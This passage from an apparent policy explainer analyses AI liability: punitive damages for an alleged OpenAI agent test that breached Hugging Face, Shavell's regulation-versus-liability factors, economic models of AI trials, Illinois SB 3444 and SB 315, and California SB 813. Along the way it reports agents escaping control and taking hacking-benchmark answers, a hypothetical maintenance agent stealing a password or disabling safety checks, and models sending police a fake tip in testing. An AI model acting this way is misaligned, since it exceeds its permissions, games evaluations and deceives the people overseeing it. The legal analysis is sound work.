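Under Weil's rule, the amount OpenAI owed would depend almost entirely on the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the breach cost Hugging Face $5 million, and the feared catastrophe was agents spreading malicious code through the models Hugging Face hosts, causing $1 trillion more harm than OpenAI could pay for. The table assumes OpenAI should have expected the test to cause a total of $5 million in harm that it could pay for.

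| Chance of catastrophe from the test | Punitive damages | Ratio to Hugging Face's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | 0.2 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 2 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 20 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 200 to 1 |

The $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested would match a chance of one in 10,000. An award that large would be well above the $45 million that the Supreme Court's guidance on single-digit ratios would allow here.

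To choose a row, a court would have needed to know what OpenAI believed about the risk before the test began, and nobody outside the company had seen that evidence in July. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes the reported data compromise as fairly benign because the agents took answers to a hacking benchmark. OpenAI could argue that agents with such a narrow aim were never likely to cause a catastrophe. But Porcaro also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. With that delay, OpenAI would have struggled to stop agents that were doing something worse.

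The court would also need a full list of similar incidents to estimate $C_T$. If OpenAI should have expected $20 million of payable harm across all its victims, Hugging Face would receive a quarter of the amounts in the table. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of its losses of control.

The hardest dispute would probably be over elasticity. Hugging Face would say that OpenAI should have cut the agents off from the internet, which would have made both this breach and a catastrophe less likely. OpenAI could reply that the cheapest precaution was to keep the benchmark's answers where the agents had no reason to look for them, which would have prevented this breach but done almost nothing to reduce larger dangers. If the court agreed with OpenAI, it would award little or nothing in punitive damages.

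## Safety rules, and legal protection for firms that follow them

Courts can make a firm pay for a near miss only after it has happened. If the first virus to escape from a laboratory is lethal, a lawsuit comes too late to prevent the harm, but an inspector might have found the missing containment check a month earlier. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared safety rules with lawsuits and identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

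### Shavell's four factors

Liability has an advantage over safety rules because a developer knows how it trained its agent and which tests the agent failed, while a regulator has to ask. A regulator that knows little also tends to impose the same rule on very different firms. Suppose it requires two developers to run the $150 million testing programme. For the first, which sells the maintenance agent, the programme prevents $500 million of expected harm a year. For the second, whose agents only book restaurant tables, it prevents $10 million. Society gains a net $350 million from the rule at the first developer and loses a net $140 million at the second.

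A firm liable for all the harm it causes would make the right choice in both cases. But if the first developer has only $20 billion, it skips the programme under strict liability, as the second does. Society is still $210 million a year better off under the clumsy rule than when both developers skip the programme.

Developers also have less of a knowledge advantage over regulators than companies usually do, because they cannot fully predict how their own agents will behave. A regulator that receives incident reports from every developer might notice a pattern before any one company does. But detailed rules may go out of date quickly as AI changes. For that reason, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues for starting with mandatory transparency.

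Safety rules have an advantage over liability when a developer couldn't pay for the harm its agent might cause. A regulator can order the developer to limit how many machines its agent updates at once, even if the developer has too little money for the threat of a lawsuit to make it do so. The regulator can also stop sales before anything goes wrong, which is a serious threat even to a company with no money. Rules also have an advantage when a developer might never be sued, since an inspector doesn't need to find a depositor willing to go to court over a $40 late fee.

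The cost of administering safety rules depends on which firms they cover. Inspectors must be paid every year, even in years without accidents, when lawsuits cost little. Inspecting every small IT contractor would be far too expensive. But if the few frontier developers created $1 billion of expected harm a year, an agency that spent $50 million a year regulating them would pay for itself by reducing that harm by 5%.

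Shavell concluded that governments had broadly chosen sensibly by leaving typical accidents mainly to tort law and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. The risks from frontier developers look more like the second kind. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that neither tool is always better and that using both is generally best. Rules can require precautions that an inspector can check, while liability gives developers a reason to take the hidden ones too.

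### A model of testing and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) apply a similar comparison to AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine one developer who sells an algorithm to $N$ identical households and chooses how novel to make it. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to outsiders is harder to predict. The developer suffers that harm too, but only as much as one household does.

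Let $B$ be the households' total benefit and $d$ the damage to each household. Society gains from a full release only if

$$B \ge (N+1)d$$

The extra 1 stands for the developer. Without regulation, the developer releases the algorithm whenever $B \ge d$, because it can charge households the whole benefit and considers only the damage it suffers. Suppose a million households would each gain $100 from an agent that did $1,000 of damage to each of them. The developer would collect $100 million and suffer $1,000 of damage, while the households would suffer $1 billion. Each household would still buy the agent, because refusing would not protect it from the agents that others bought.

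In the 2024 revision, the developer can first try the algorithm on a very small group and learn exactly how much damage it does. Requiring a trial achieves little without liability, because the developer would sell an agent even after learning that it does $1 billion of damage. Requiring a regulator's approval works better, but the developer still chooses an algorithm that is too novel because it cares too little about the harm the regulator allows.

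In this model, unlimited liability solves the whole problem, while limited liability, modeled as a cap on damages equal to the developer's revenue, solves half of it. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of doing the $1 billion of damage and an 80% chance of doing none. A developer liable for everything would expect to pay $200 million, twice its revenue, so it would run a trial first. With the cap, it would expect to pay only $20 million and keep $80 million, so it would release the agent to everyone immediately.

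Once a trial has shown that the agent is harmful, however, even capped liability leaves the developer no reason to keep it on the market, because the developer would have to hand over its entire $100 million. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend combining compulsory trials with liability. This gives the best possible result whenever a trial is worthwhile, and the developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release the agent afterward. When immediate release would have been better, the trial delays it, but trials are short compared with a product's life.

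The result depends heavily on the trial revealing the damage. If each contractor has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the data-centre accident, a year-long trial with 1,000 contractors has about a 0.1% chance of producing it. A developer with $20 billion would learn little from the trial about a $100 billion accident, and the cap would still distort its decision.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) changed both their earlier model and its main conclusion. Some uncertainty can now remain after the trial, and developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, which cannot observe their beliefs. Liability then fails even without a cap, because a developer that thinks an accident is impossible doesn't expect to pay for one. A tax on expected harm is also inadequate, partly because optimistic developers want to run trials on too many people.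 In this model, the best policy is for the regulator to decide whether an algorithm needs a trial and how large it should be, then use the results to approve or withdraw the algorithm.

The reversal arises partly because the new model begins with an algorithm that the developer has already designed, so the developer can no longer respond to an approval rule by designing something too novel. The model also evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is wrong rather than the developer, the approval rule will keep good agents off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risks. They think testing and approval become more attractive when the two disagree, when developers cannot pay, or when victims cannot prove who harmed them.

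In other theoretical work, Chen et al. find that liability cannot produce fully efficient results when developers can direct research specifically at extreme risks, and that regulation limiting those risks can do better. Anthropic's Amodei argued for such regulation in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). He said that frontier models should undergo outside testing, as airplanes do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail.

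### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration takes the opposite view. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Shavell's first factor is the best argument for their position. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of, and to keep looking after it has met every written requirement.

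Legal experts doubt that existing law does what Bessent wants, because the federal hacking law requires intent and it is unclear whether the developer or the deployer should be held liable. Congress could fix some of these problems by passing bills that widen liability, such as Trahan's draft, which Stanciuc says would cover harm that a developer took reasonable care to avoid. But no liability law can make a developer with $20 billion pay the full cost of a $100 billion accident. Bessent's argument works when developers can afford the damages and victims can prove their case.

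The administration has relied on more than lawsuits. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. Prompt reports would also make liability more effective, since victims cannot sue over an incident that a developer keeps secret.

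### Illinois SB 3444

Some legislators have offered developers a trade, in which those that follow safety rules gain protection from lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a 2026 bill better known as SB 3444, would have protected developers only from claims over "critical harms". That means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. A frontier model, defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations or $100 million of computing to train, must have caused the harm or materially enabled it in one of two ways:

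- someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model acted without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it

The maintenance agent could meet the second condition if it stole an administrator's password to break into a locked system and the damage was large enough. If it only switched off a safety check on machines it had permission to use, the developer would find it harder to claim protection, because a technician who did the same might not be committing a crime.

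To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its tests at the time of release. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of matters such as how the developer tests for critical harms and whether it uses outside assessors. The bill doesn't require anyone to judge whether the tests are adequate, and the developer may redact trade secrets. A new model doesn't need a protocol or report if the developer reasonably foresees no material difference from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

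A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. These conditions would be more demanding, but the developer could choose to avoid them.

The table shows what a careless but not reckless developer with $20 billion would pay in property damages if fewer than 100 people were hurt and the accident otherwise qualified.

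| Property damage | Under ordinary negligence law | Under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $0 |

The developer would pay less for a $5 billion accident than for a $200 million one. In the last row, victims already recover only a fifth of their losses because the developer cannot pay more, and the bill would take away that fifth. The developer's liability insurer would owe nothing either. Victims could still sue the contractor, which the bill does not protect, for its $2 million.

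The bill's protection begins at $1 billion, but a developer with $20 billion currently has good reason to worry about a $5 billion judgment. For companies as rich as Alphabet, the bill would remove an incentive that is still strong at $100 billion. A supporter could argue that liability does so little for harms this large that removing it hardly matters. That would be more convincing if real safety rules replaced liability, or if the protection began where the developer's money ran out.

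Negligence law already protects careful developers, so SB 3444 would mainly help careless ones. Under negligence, the developer with $20 billion has good reason to run the $150 million testing programme, because doing so avoids $200 million a year in expected damages. The bill would let it avoid the same damages by publishing two documents and following its own protocol, unless a court found that skipping the programme was reckless. The requirement that no human meaningfully intervene makes this worse, because it would be easier for a developer to claim protection for an unsupervised agent.

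OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* calls this a notable shift for OpenAI, which had mostly opposed restrictive bills, and reports that critics found the measure unusually permissive. Supporters argue that developers need uniform standards instead of different rules in every state, and that fear of unpredictable lawsuits would slow useful innovation. The bill would have accepted compliance with another state's similar framework, and would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

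They have a point about unpredictability. One accident could lead to trials in dozens of states, where juries might disagree about what testing a careful developer should have done, and even a developer that won every case would have large legal bills. But uniform rules don't require immunity. Federal car safety law sets national standards and provides that meeting them does not excuse a manufacturer from common-law liability. Developers could also ask for a clearer standard of care and still accept liability for failing to meet it. The nuclear industry's liability cap at least came with insurance and industry payments for victims, whereas SB 3444 offered victims no other source of money.

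The bill failed to advance. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on 4 February 2026, and the Senate extended its committee deadline three times before sending it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists it as in committee since that date.

Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors every year. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the audit duty begins in 2028 and state officials will enforce the law. SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue.

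### California's SB 813

California considered a similar trade and then dropped it. An early version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to audit developers and certify AI models, according to BillTrack50. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected the developers of certified models in civil suits. If the data-centre accident had happened under that version, the stroke patient might have had to overcome that presumption as well as prove her case.

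The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives no such protection. It creates a system for approving expert AI auditors, called independent verification organizations, but developers don't have to hire one. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

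US courts already treat compliance with safety rules in much the same way, as evidence of care that a jury can reject. The developer could tell the jury that an independent expert had examined its controls. The patient could reply that the expert never tested what the agent does when a safety check blocks its work. She could also point out that the developer paid for the audit, which is allowed at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

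Audits would be more useful as evidence if an established profession existed to carry them out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter about an earlier bill in which business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called AI auditing "virtually non-existent." SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office, but the state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an independent verification organization.
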